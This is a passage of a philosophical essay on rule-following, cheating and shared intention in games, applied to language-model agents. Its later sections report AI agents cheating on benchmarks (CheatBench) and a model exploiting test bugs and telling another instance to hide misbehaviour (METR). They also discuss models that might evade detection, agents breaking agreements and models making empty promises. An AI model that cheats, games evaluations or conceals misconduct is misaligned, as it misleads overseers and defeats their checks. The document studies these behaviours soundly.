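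Players who notice a mistake but don't correct it pose a different problem. If Leo counts the marks, notices the extra X and says nothing, he needn't have been following another rule. He may just want to go home. Yamada's weaker idea fits this case better. If someone in the habit of checking her alarm clock forgets one night, this is noteworthy in a way that it wouldn't be for someone without the habit, even if nobody criticises her. Leo may likewise recognise the extra X as a departure from the rule without doing anything about it.

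So a disposition to correct mistakes can't define rule-following, but it can still be good evidence of it. The evidence is best when the agent learns a fact that reveals the mistake, such as the number of Xs, and corrects the mistake before anyone points it out. If Mia tries another square after someone tells her that her move is wrong, this may show only that she responds to being told.

### Illegal moves by language models

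*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large set of results on how often language models make mistakes in games. Eleven models played chess against one another, with 40 games for each pair. The models were among the strongest available in February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

At each turn, a model received the position and all previous moves in standard notation, but no list of legal moves. If it proposed an illegal move, the harness (the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its moves) returned only a message that the move was invalid. The model then had up to three more attempts, and lost the game if all three failed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call each forced retry a "rethink" and include retries caused by badly formatted moves, so the figures slightly overstate how often models broke the rules of chess.

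Gemini 3 Pro, the top-rated model, averaged fewer than 0.2 rethinks per game against every opponent, and GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and o3 sometimes needed about 0.5 to 1.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten.

In games with many rethinks, only about 10% to 20% of the rethinks came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the models had memorised standard openings. If so, the models' early moves may fit the rules of chess because they repeat legal games, and those moves are weaker evidence that the rules guide the models. Later positions are more complex and less familiar, and a common mistake in them was leaving the king in check.

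Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, tested six older models on ludo, a race game in which each player moves four pieces according to rolls of a die. They gave each model the rules and 480 board positions, again without a list of legal moves. The results are already history as a measure of what models can do, but they show more clearly which rules the models broke. Without any instruction to play in a particular style, the average rates of illegal moves were:

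| Model | Illegal moves |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 40% |

Almost all of Qwen-Plus's illegal moves broke the rule that a piece in ludo must reach the finish by an exact roll. In positions that tested this rule, the model chose an illegal move 43% of the time, while in nine of the other ten categories it made none. It may have been correctly playing a variant of ludo without the exact-roll rule, as the quadder correctly quads. But it chose a legal move in the other 57% of those positions, so an unreliable grasp of the official rule seems at least as likely. Telling the model only where the piece would land, and seeing whether it changed its move, would help to decide between these explanations.

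An earlier experiment suggests that knowing which moves are legal isn't always enough to prevent mistakes. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had each model play 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The model could ask for the board and a list of legal moves, and had three attempts to give a valid response at each step. On average, the 15 models trained to reason before answering, such as o3, lost 24.4% of their games because they failed to follow the instructions. The 29 other models, such as GPT-4o, lost 71.9% this way. These models are now outdated.

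The failures in *LLM CHESS* include sending invalid commands and running out of steps without making a move. The models had to follow both the rules of chess and the harness's rules for submitting a move. A model that sends a legal move in the wrong format has broken only the harness's rules, like a chess player who writes the right move on the wrong line of a scoresheet.

### A model trained only on Othello

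If a model is small enough, researchers can also look inside it for signs of a mistake. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a model with about 25 million parameters that other researchers had trained on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. It receives only a list of moves and predicts the next one. In Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Cao and colleagues distinguished three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent.

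OthelloGPT's probability of making an illegal move stayed low for most of the game and reached 7.1% near the end. Cao and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds of illegal move apart.

The probes show that OthelloGPT's activity contains information about legality, but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work. The model also had no opportunity to take a move back in the experiment. It is therefore too early to conclude that OthelloGPT notices its mistakes.

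Cao and colleagues also describe a finding by Vafa and colleagues that resembles Kripke's problem. A version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games made almost only legal moves in similar games. But it sometimes treated a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another, although both openings led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Its nearly perfect record in familiar games was therefore consistent with both the rules of Othello and some pattern that differed from them in other games. Unlike Kripke's sceptic, the researchers could find where the two differed by testing new cases.

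### How a harness makes the record fit the rules

A harness can make the moves in a game fit the rules even if the players don't follow them. Suppose two programs play tic-tac-toe by naming one of the nine squares at random, without information about the grid. The harness enforces three of the four Rules of Play by calling the programs alternately, giving one Xs and the other Os, and stopping the game when there is a line or the grid is full.

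The remaining rule is that each mark must go into an empty square. Without further help, the chance that the first five marks all land in empty squares is 8/9 × 7/9 × 6/9 × 5/9, or about 26%. If the harness rejects full squares and allows four attempts per turn, as *Game Arena* does in chess, this chance rises to about 95%. Even on the fifth turn, when four squares are full, a program fails only if it picks a full square four times in a row, which has a probability of (4/9)⁴, or about 4%. If the harness replaces an illegal choice with a random legal one, the chance of getting through all five turns is 100%.

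The programs don't follow the rule about empty squares any more closely in the third case than in the first. But a log of only the accepted marks would look like a game between two careful players.

Retries help a guesser much less in chess. A player can pair a starting square with a different destination square in 4,032 ways, but usually only a few dozen of these are legal moves, so four random guesses will rarely include one. When Gemini 3 Pro finishes a game with hardly any rethinks, the harness can't be the main reason its moves are legal. A filtered record is therefore stronger evidence about a player when the filter is harder to pass by luck.

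Harnesses also differ in what they do after an illegal attempt. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, who tested models that are now outdated on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, gave them the list of legal moves and also let them retry up to ten times. Other harnesses act in the model's place:

| Game | After an illegal or unreadable attempt | What the record of play may then contain |
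|---|---|---|
| Chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Up to three retries | A legal move, or a loss |
| Poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | One retry | A check or fold that the model didn't choose |
| Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | A limited number of retries | A skipped turn, which the rules allow |
| Ludo, Jain and Kumar | No retry | A random legal move |
| Board games, Yao and colleagues | Up to ten retries | A legal move, or a loss |

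A model playing through such a harness arguably still takes part in a game, since the harness acts like a referee who sends illegal moves back. *Game Arena* even specifies a penalty, so by Ludwig's reasoning about fouls, a rejected move and the resulting loss both fit the description of chess as played there. But the moves finally played don't show whether the rules guide the model, because the harness filters out illegal ones. Judging that requires the model's first attempts and what it did after each rejection. Jain and Kumar recorded illegal moves before replacing them. If they had kept only the moves finally played, Qwen2.5-7B would have had the same perfect record of legal moves as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

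## When an agent only pretends to follow the rules

Mia and Leo start another game of tic-tac-toe, and again the phone rings after the third mark. This time Mia remembers that it is Leo's turn. While he is out of the room, she puts an X in square 7 to complete the diagonal, assuming he won't count the marks. The blackboard looks just as it did after her honest mistake, with three Xs and one O.

Ludwig calls this a deceptive deviation, a departure from the rules by someone who pretends to follow them without fully intending to. The term covers cheating, such as Mia's extra X, and what he calls goal negation, where a player pretends to be trying to win.

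### Losing on purpose

Suppose a father lets his daughter beat him at chess. He leaves his queen where she can take it. When she takes it, he frowns so that she will think he is trying to win. All his moves are legal, and a record of the game would show only that he played badly.

Jankovic and Ludwig leave open whether playing chess includes aiming to win, and so whether he played at all. Bernard Suits thought that playing a game does include aiming to win. He called people who make the moves without this aim "triflers", and held that they participate in the institution of the game but don't genuinely play it. In *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, Reiland discusses the television series *Squid Game*, in which people in debt have to play children's games and the organisers kill the losers. One woman deliberately loses a game of marbles to save her opponent, and Reiland agrees that she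 isn't playing it.

A trifler can be open about not trying to win. If the father had told his daughter, they could have gone through the game together as a lesson. Because he hides it, she thinks they are competing when they aren't. Both do intend that they make legal moves until somebody is checkmated, so they seem to have produced a game of chess together, though they didn't have a contest.

### Ludwig's case that a cheat isn't playing

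Cheating conflicts more directly with the joint intention that Ludwig requires of players. Mia intends to break a rule while Leo believes that they are both following the rules, so she doesn't intend that they both follow them. Without that intention, her marks aren't part of a game and she is only pretending to play.

Mia's convincing performance didn't make her a player, even though everyone would have said she was playing. Ludwig compares the cheat to someone who pretends to be a surgeon, who may wear the gown and fool the whole ward but still isn't a surgeon.

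The comparison with the impostor surgeon shows that appearances aren't enough, but it doesn't settle what else is needed. Being a surgeon takes training and a licence, but an impostor who removes somebody's appendix has still performed an operation, even though he had no right to. Someone who thinks that cheats are still playing the game could say that Mia likewise had no right to make her mark but made it in a real game. Ludwig can reply that we can describe removing an appendix without mentioning anyone's intention to follow rules, whereas he thinks we can't describe playing tic-tac-toe that way. But then the argument depends on his analysis of games, which the comparison only illustrates.

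The analysis also has the awkward implication that Leo wasn't playing tic-tac-toe. The game takes two players, so if Mia wasn't playing, Leo wasn't either, even though he intended to play and did everything a player does. A man who lost $500 to a card sharp would normally think he had been playing poker, although victims of cheating do sometimes say that it wasn't a real game.

### Can a cheat win?

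Suits reached a similar conclusion without relying on joint intentions. His short definition of playing a game is a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In full, it has three parts. To play a game is to:

1. attempt to achieve a specific state of affairs,
2. using only means that the rules permit, where the rules prohibit more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones,
3. and accepting the rules just because they make such activity possible.

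Golfers, for example, try to get a ball into a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, because one can describe it without mentioning the game. Carrying the ball to the hole would be easier, but the rules require hitting it with a club, and golfers accept this because otherwise they couldn't play golf. He calls their acceptance the lusory attitude.

If this definition is right, nobody can win a game while breaking its rules, because winning a game requires playing it, and playing it requires using only permitted means. A runner who cuts across the grass may finish first, but she hasn't won. Philosophers of sport call this the logical incompatibility thesis.

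The thesis seems to make cheating impossible. As Pruss (2024) states the objection, one has to play a game to cheat at it, so if cheats don't play, they don't cheat. Pruss accepts this result for someone playing alone. For example, people who try to finish video games as fast as possible sometimes decide for themselves which glitches they may exploit. If such a player breaks his own rule, he has switched to a different game. Mia can't switch games this way, because Leo hasn't agreed to it.

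Ludwig could also avoid the contradiction by saying that cheating at a game only requires pretending to play it. "Cheating at chess" would then work like "faking a Vermeer", which a forger can do without producing a Vermeer. But this doesn't give us a reason to believe that cheats aren't playing.

Suits handles fouls by treating a rule with a fixed penalty as an extension of the constitutive rules, so a hockey player who breaks one for tactical advantage is still playing. On his view, breaking a constitutive rule itself means failing, at least in that respect, to play at all. Reiland, in *Constitutive Rules*, objects that this makes some rules look more central than others when they aren't. Boxing prohibits kicks, headbutts and low blows. A fighter who kicks has stopped boxing, but one who headbutts gets a warning or loses a point and carries on. Yet all three prohibitions are equally important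 to what boxing is, so we can't defend the thesis by saying that players can break only the less important rules and still be playing.

### Rules that apply to those who break them

Reiland regards cheating as deliberate rule-breaking by someone who tries to avoid detection and the penalty. He also argues that if players who break a rule by accident can still be playing, so can players who break it on purpose. If Mia's honest mistake didn't stop her from playing, it is hard to see how making the same mark knowingly could. Ludwig answers that her intention has changed, and on his view the intention made it a game.

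Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher whom Reiland quotes, thinks that someone can engage in an activity while breaking its constitutive rules. Someone who speaks ungrammatical English, for example, is still speaking English. Williamson also thinks that we may assert only what we know, and that we can criticise someone for breaking this rule precisely because he has made an assertion. Reiland adds that a liar couldn't deceive anyone unless he had asserted something.

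The comparison with lying is of limited help to Mia, because she can deceive Leo without her X being a genuine move. He only has to take it for one, just as a forged banknote can buy groceries. Reiland concedes that some rules can't be broken within a game. If a player pushes a pawn two squares after it has already moved, the piece is in a new place on the board, but the position in the game hasn't changed. Mia's X may be like this, since the Rules of Play don't cover what happens after somebody moves twice. In that case she may still be in a game with Leo, but the position is the same as it was before the phone rang.

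A chess player who secretly gets advice from a computer breaks the rule against outside help, but each of her moves is legal, so the position changes in the normal way. The list of moves may not reveal that she cheated.

A cheat can still meet Reiland's condition that the rules be in force for him, for example by having accepted them. Reiland draws on A. J. Kreider, a philosopher of sport, for the idea that accepting a rule means committing oneself to following it. People can break their commitments, so a cheat can accept a rule and then violate it. When several people play, Reiland thinks they make this commitment publicly, much like a promise. Gilbert's joint commitment may likewise bind a cheat, since it arises from what the parties openly express to each other.

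Kreider also points out that some games have rules so complicated that only the officials understand them. If players had to put the rules in force themselves, people who don't fully understand them couldn't play. Reiland answers that somebody else can do it. The organisers of *Squid Game* put the rules of each game in force for participants who would die if they refused. This suggests that people can play by common rules without having decided together to do so. Reiland requires only that whoever puts the rules in force does so to make the activity possible. Traffic rules don't turn driving into a game, because the authorities impose them for safety.

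Soccer provides a hard case for Ludwig and Suits. In November 2009, France and Ireland were level in extra time of a World Cup play-off when Thierry Henry controlled the ball with his hand and passed it to William Gallas, who scored. The referee missed the handball, and France went to the World Cup. Even if Henry handled the ball on purpose and hoped that nobody would notice, it is very hard to believe that he wasn't playing soccer. Suits's thesis about winning is easier to accept, since one can say that the officials awarded France a victory that the team hadn't won.

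A defender of Ludwig could say that Henry intended to follow the rules for the whole two hours except for a second or two. That seems reasonable, but playing then requires only an intention to keep most of the rules most of the time. A card sharp who has marked the whole pack doesn't intend even that, so Ludwig's verdict is more plausible for the card sharp than for Henry. Reiland treats the two alike because the rules were in force for both, but a player can be subject to the rules without intending with the others to follow them.

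### What the honest player is doing

Leo's intention is the same whether or not Mia cheats. He intends that the two of them play and believes that she intends it too. Whether he acts jointly with her depends on what he can be wrong about while still doing so.

Schönherr describes Sarah and Bob, who both intend to go jogging together. Bob would give up if it rained, but Sarah believes that he wouldn't, and she would stay at home if she knew the truth. The sun shines and they complete their run. Schönherr says that they jogged together. On his account, each person needs to believe that the other's intention will survive the circumstances that matter to her, but this belief may be false.

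He also argues that such cases are too common to dismiss. People are often wrong about how firmly others intend something, and if that were enough to prevent joint action, much less of what we do with others would count as joint.

His examples involve honest mistakes, but we can extend the reasoning to deceit. Suppose Mia would have cheated if the phone had rung, but it never rang. She is then in Bob's position, and she and Leo seem to have played tic-tac-toe. Her hidden willingness to cheat affected the game no more than Bob's dislike of rain affected the run. If the phone does ring and she adds the X, the comparison no longer helps her, because the ringing phone corresponds to the rain that Sarah was worried about.

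In another of Schönherr's cases, two people travel from Baltimore to Philadelphia. One wants them to go on to New York, and the other to Ocean City. Each wrongly believes that they share a destination, and would have travelled alone without that belief. They discover the mismatch in Philadelphia. Schönherr says that they went to Philadelphia together, because they both intended to do so and supported each other on the way exactly as they would have with a common destination.

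The father and daughter at the chessboard resemble these travellers. The daughter intends that they play a legal game to see who is better, and the father intends that they play one to cheer her up. Mia and Leo resemble them only up to the third mark, and only if Mia hadn't yet decided to cheat. After that, Mia isn't supporting Leo's play, because she has taken his turn.

One objection is that people act together only if nobody would change their plans on learning what the others really intend. Schönherr rejects a requirement of this kind, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, because it would also exclude Sarah and Bob. Another objection is that people who act together should be able to give the same true answer when asked why they are doing their parts. The travellers would each give a different answer, and both answers would be false. This is a more serious problem for people with conflicting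 destinations than for Sarah and Bob, who could both truthfully say they were out for a run.

### Bluffing within the rules

A poker player who bets heavily on a poor hand is trying to deceive the others, but he isn't cheating. The rules allow bluffing, and everyone at the table intends to play a game in which the others may bluff. A player with an ace up his sleeve deceives the others about whether he is following the rules. Bluffing is therefore compatible with a joint intention to follow the rules, but hiding an ace isn't.

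Computer scientists have defined deception in a way that doesn't depend on this distinction. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs influence one another. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

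1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition;
3. S doesn't believe the proposition.

The definition explains belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. S intentionally causes a decision if S would have been willing to choose a different strategy, here an honest one, had that decision been guaranteed anyway.

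In their example, a signaller is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows its type. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

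Suppose the opponent attacks only when the signaller retreats. The signaller's payoffs are then:

| Type | Signaller's choice | Does the opponent attack? | Signaller's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | No | 3 |
| Strong | Retreat | Yes | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | No | 2 |
| Weak | Retreat | Yes | 1 |

So the signaller does best to defend, whatever its type. The opponent does best not to attack a signaller that defends, because nine out of ten such signallers are strong, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same.

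When a weak signaller defends, the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The opponent acts as if it had observed strength, but would have attacked if it had observed weakness. The signaller causes this decision intentionally, since a weak signaller would retreat and collect all 3 points if the opponent were certain not to attack.

The third condition holds because the signaller defends whatever its type. Since its behaviour doesn't depend on its type, by this definition it has no belief about its type, even though it has observed it. The definition is convenient for testing programs, but "belief" here means less than it usually does.

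The weak signaller is bluffing, because it makes only moves that the game allows. We can identify cheating by applying the same definition to the proposition that the players are keeping to the rules. Leo carries on as if Mia had kept to the rules, and would have objected if he had seen her take the extra turn. Mia intends him to carry on this way, though she doesn't believe that she kept to the rules. The definition covers both bluffing and cheating, and we can tell them apart by the proposition involved.

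Sahbane and colleagues also tried to train agents not to deceive. One method removes the signaller's influence on the other agent's decision during training. This made the signaller in the war game honest. In a second game, the signaller could gain only by telling the other agent which number to bet on, and it learned nothing because the method had also removed honest influence. Another method rejects a strategy only if a check finds that it deceives, and it produced the best honest strategy in both games. The check goes through every possible situation, which may be impractical in anything much larger than these toy examples.

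### CheatBench

In September 2026, Phan, Yang and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, released *CHEATBENCH*, a test of whether AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult. They gave nine agents tasks in ten categories, including mathematical research, creative writing, business documents and board games. Each agent consisted of a model and a harness, except in one category that used plain chat.

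Most tasks have a context that implies honest work, such as a job interview or a tournament, and a clue that leads to a way of cheating, such as looking at someone else's answer. Acting on the clue in specified ways counts as cheating, but finding it does not. In many tasks, even a failed attempt counts. In most categories, the score is the percentage of episodes in which the agent attempted to cheat. One category instead measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards what the user believes or hopes. The overall score is the average of the ten category scores.

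| Agent | Overall (%) | Chess and Go (%) | Software engineering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 25 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 34 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 82 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 93 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 100 | 15 |

An agent's behavior in one kind of task poorly predicts its behavior in another. GPT-6 Sol never looked for existing solutions to the software problems, but it tried to cheat in most of its board games. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest overall score, cheated in 62% of the mathematics episodes.

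Some of these agents may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In the board games, the instructions describe the tournament as a test of the agent's own playing ability, but don't explicitly forbid help from a chess or Go program. Phan and colleagues rely on common sense here, as an interviewer would. Reiland regards a closed-book exam as a game whose rules the teacher puts in force, so the agents could break a rule without having accepted it. But a teacher normally states the rules, and the fewer rules the instructions state, the less certain it is that an agent has broken one.

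A separate chess experiment shows how much the wording of instructions can matter. The original instructions said the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent could do unaided. GPT-6 Astra sought help from a chess program in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. After Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to refer to chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop is large.

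Phan and colleagues also added explicit reminders to the CheatBench tasks. The table gives the average scores of the four agents they tested:

| Agent | No reminder (%) | "Submit your own work" (%) | "Don't cheat!" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 16 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 80 | 59 |

GPT-6 Astra almost stopped cheating once it was explicitly told not to, so it may have cheated earlier partly because it read the task differently. This explanation doesn't work for Gemini, which kept cheating in most categories after being told not to.

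It also doesn't work for an episode with Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. The agent had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the agent's abilities. After a checker had rejected seven of its designs, the agent wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent what it could do and that it shouldn't look. In its next action, it opened the colleague's file. Whatever one thinks about the intentions of language models, the agent wasn't working with a rule that allowed this.

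In several categories, the checker accepts only a planted answer or a near copy of somebody else's work, so an honest agent keeps failing. These tasks therefore show what agents do after repeated failure, and the same agents might cheat less when honest work can succeed. On the other hand, Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

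CheatBench measures something broader than deceptive deviation in Ludwig's sense. In most categories, an agent that looks at a forbidden answer and then admits it still counts as cheating. This is a sensible test of whether agents respect a restriction, but an agent that confesses isn't pretending to have followed the rules. Measuring pretence would also require knowing what the agents told their assessors.

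In the board games, the agents were themselves deceived about their opponent. They were told it was another model's agent, but it was a specialised chess or Go program. Ludwig's question about Leo arises for an honest agent too, since it intended to play against something that wasn't there.

### Three scores for one model

How testers classify cheating can also change their estimate of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

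METR defines cheating on its tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sometimes the model uncovered hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

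| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These treatments resemble different answers to whether a cheat can play and win. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which fits Suits's thesis that a cheat can't win. Discarding cheating attempts treats them as if no game had taken place, as Ludwig's analysis suggests. Counting them as successes makes the result depend only on whether the model got a passing score, which Suits would call the prelusory goal.

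The choice affects how the model ranks against others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is more than 20 times as long.

METR can't use a philosophical view about cheating to decide which figure is right, because it wants to know what the model can do. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overestimates its ability if it couldn't. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model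 wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is an attempt to make others believe that nothing went wrong, unlike a forbidden shortcut that the model openly reports. METR published its findings under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

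METR found it somewhat reassuring that so much of the misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to evade detection. METR says testers can't rule this out in an ordinary evaluation before release, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

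## Whether AI agents can share an intention

Ludwig's 2014 analysis of games mentions a computer that simulates a player, but leaves open whether the result is a game. If playing chess requires two players who jointly intend to follow the rules, and a chess program intends nothing, then a woman at her laptop isn't playing chess against it, which is hard to accept. Ludwig could say that she is playing a game for one and the program is part of her equipment, like the shuffled pack in solitaire.

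This answer is reasonable for one person and a program, but not for two programs playing each other, because then neither player intends anything. The programs would resemble the strangers who filled in the grid on the blackboard, except that the programs' designers meant them to produce the pattern. So whether two LLM agents can play a game together, or do anything else that requires a shared intention, depends partly on whether a single LLM agent can intend anything.

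### What an intention does

One way to approach this is to ask what an intention does, and then whether anything in an AI agent does the same. Bratman's account of intention suits this method because it defines intentions by their role in planning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several such roles, following Bratman and Cohen and Levesque. Suppose an agent has to rewrite a Python program in another language and decides on Rust. If it now intends to use Rust, then:

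- The decision settles the matter, so the agent stops comparing Rust with Go.
- The agent looks for means, such as a compiler.
- It rules out options that conflict with the plan, such as deleting the compiler to save space.
- It keeps to the plan and checks whether its attempts are working, until it succeeds or has a reason to stop.

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it never settles a question or looks for another way to heat the room.

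On Bratman's account, sharing an intention also requires agents to have meshing subplans and to be responsive to each other. The shared intention gives them a framework for bargaining. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes cooperative intentions, which need the active cooperation of everyone involved, from coordinated ones, which an agent can carry out alone by using what it knows about the others. For example, an agent that installs updates at night because it knows the others work by day has only a coordinated intention.

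### Do the models only imitate planning?

Language models learn from human text, which is full of people announcing plans and carrying them out. A model might therefore talk and act like someone with an intention without having one. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) cites Bender and Koller, and Shanahan, for the warning that a model's behaviour may not be evidence of true intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes there is no strong evidence that these systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

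The philosopher Daniel Dennett is more permissive. He thinks we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us explain and predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ned Block have argued that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for such a representation in the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B.

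The researchers gave the model lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) whose output indicated which task came next. They fed this output into a separate run of the model and prompted it to name the operation being performed. When the output came from three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began writing the code for a task, the answer matched that code about 90% of the time. When they transplanted the output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same task with different code in up to 96% of cases.

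So the model has an internal state that comes before the action, helps to cause it, and leaves the means open. This state may not persist, though. It remains recognisable while the model writes the code, but a model of this kind can't carry a state forward over many tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the task description, compares it with the code so far, and works out what is left. When they changed what the attention heads read from the description partway through a task, the model switched to a different task.

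A man with severe memory loss might similarly keep to a plan by rereading a note in his pocket. Most of us would probably say he intends to do what he wrote. But if someone swaps the note, he will follow the new one without noticing, so the stability of his plan depends on the note. The model's goals are also fragile in another way, since it didn't reliably pursue them when it met obstacles. It also didn't choose its tasks, which were listed in the prompt. The experiment does answer the sceptics, but only about brief intentions to carry out the next instruction.

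*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an AI person would need beliefs about other agents' beliefs in order to cooperate with them. The paper also suggests that a model's fluency may not show that it has such beliefs, because people learn language by dealing with one another in a shared world and models don't. Experiments are unlikely to remove this doubt, but they can show whether agents act as they would if they shared an intention.

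### Agreements that don't last until the decision

*When Plans Collide*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested pairs of negotiating agents on a version of Bratman's conditions. It divides joint planning into three stages: the agents learn what they need to know about each other, commit to a joint plan, and carry out their parts. Agents that could find the best solution alone consistently failed to reach it in pairs. In the first stage they disclosed too little, in the second they settled on proposals made before anyone had the relevant information, and in the third they dropped plans they had agreed on.

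*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives detailed figures for a game of the same kind. Two agents buy materials from a common supply, each for its own projects, which the other doesn't know about. For instance, a project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither scores. Suppose there are ten units of stone and they agree that one will take six and the other four. If the second then orders five, both get nothing.

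The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which are no longer current. They kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information. In pairs of the same model, talking raised the joint score from 18% of the maximum to 63% when the agents' best individual plans conflicted most, and from 57% to 87% when those plans were fully compatible.

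But agreements often failed. Another language model, acting as a judge, found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 17% of all rounds and in 42% of the rounds in which the pair ordered too much. In some of these cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out its order from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning its own proposal. In others, the agent noticed an order that would earn it more and placed that order instead.

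Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of abandoned agreements. In a further 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen, the researchers showed both agents all the projects at the start. The judge then found misunderstandings between the agents in 1% of rounds, down from 37.5%, but abandoned agreements only fell from 14.8% to 13.8%.

This matters to whether the agents had intentions, because an agent that works out its order afresh treats a settled question as open. The rereading that Sen Sharma and colleagues describe may partly explain why the agents do this. If a model keeps a goal only by rereading the text, an agreement earlier in the conversation won't affect what it does unless it looks back at it. Nobody has tested this explanation on the negotiating agents.

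The agents' joint plans were unreliable, but it doesn't follow that they never had any. People break agreements too, and Yao, Zou and Hawkins didn't test any human pairs. Each agent earned points only for its own projects, so some of the broken agreements may have been attempts to gain at the other's expense. The judge's labels also agreed only moderately with those of human readers. In 82% of games, the pair found the best joint solution at least once.

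Clashing plans are weaker evidence against a shared intention than abandoned plans are. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a buyer who offers a concession on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in, and a seller who responds by adding accessories to bring the trade-in back down to $5,000. Each package makes sense alone, but the two work against each other. The buyer and seller can still both intend to reach a deal, just as chess players can both intend to play a game that each is trying to win.

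### Promises with nothing behind them

Someone who intends to remind a friend about the rent tomorrow has to find a way to do it, perhaps by setting an alarm. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants that promise to do such things have any means of doing them. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes has no way to send a reminder the next morning.

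Tang and colleagues gave the models 293 requests for later action. One setup had no tools, and another had only tools such as a calculator. Three other setups added a scheduler, a memory, or a way to pass requests to human staff. A response failed if the agent made an empty promise, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something feasible without using the tool that would make it happen.

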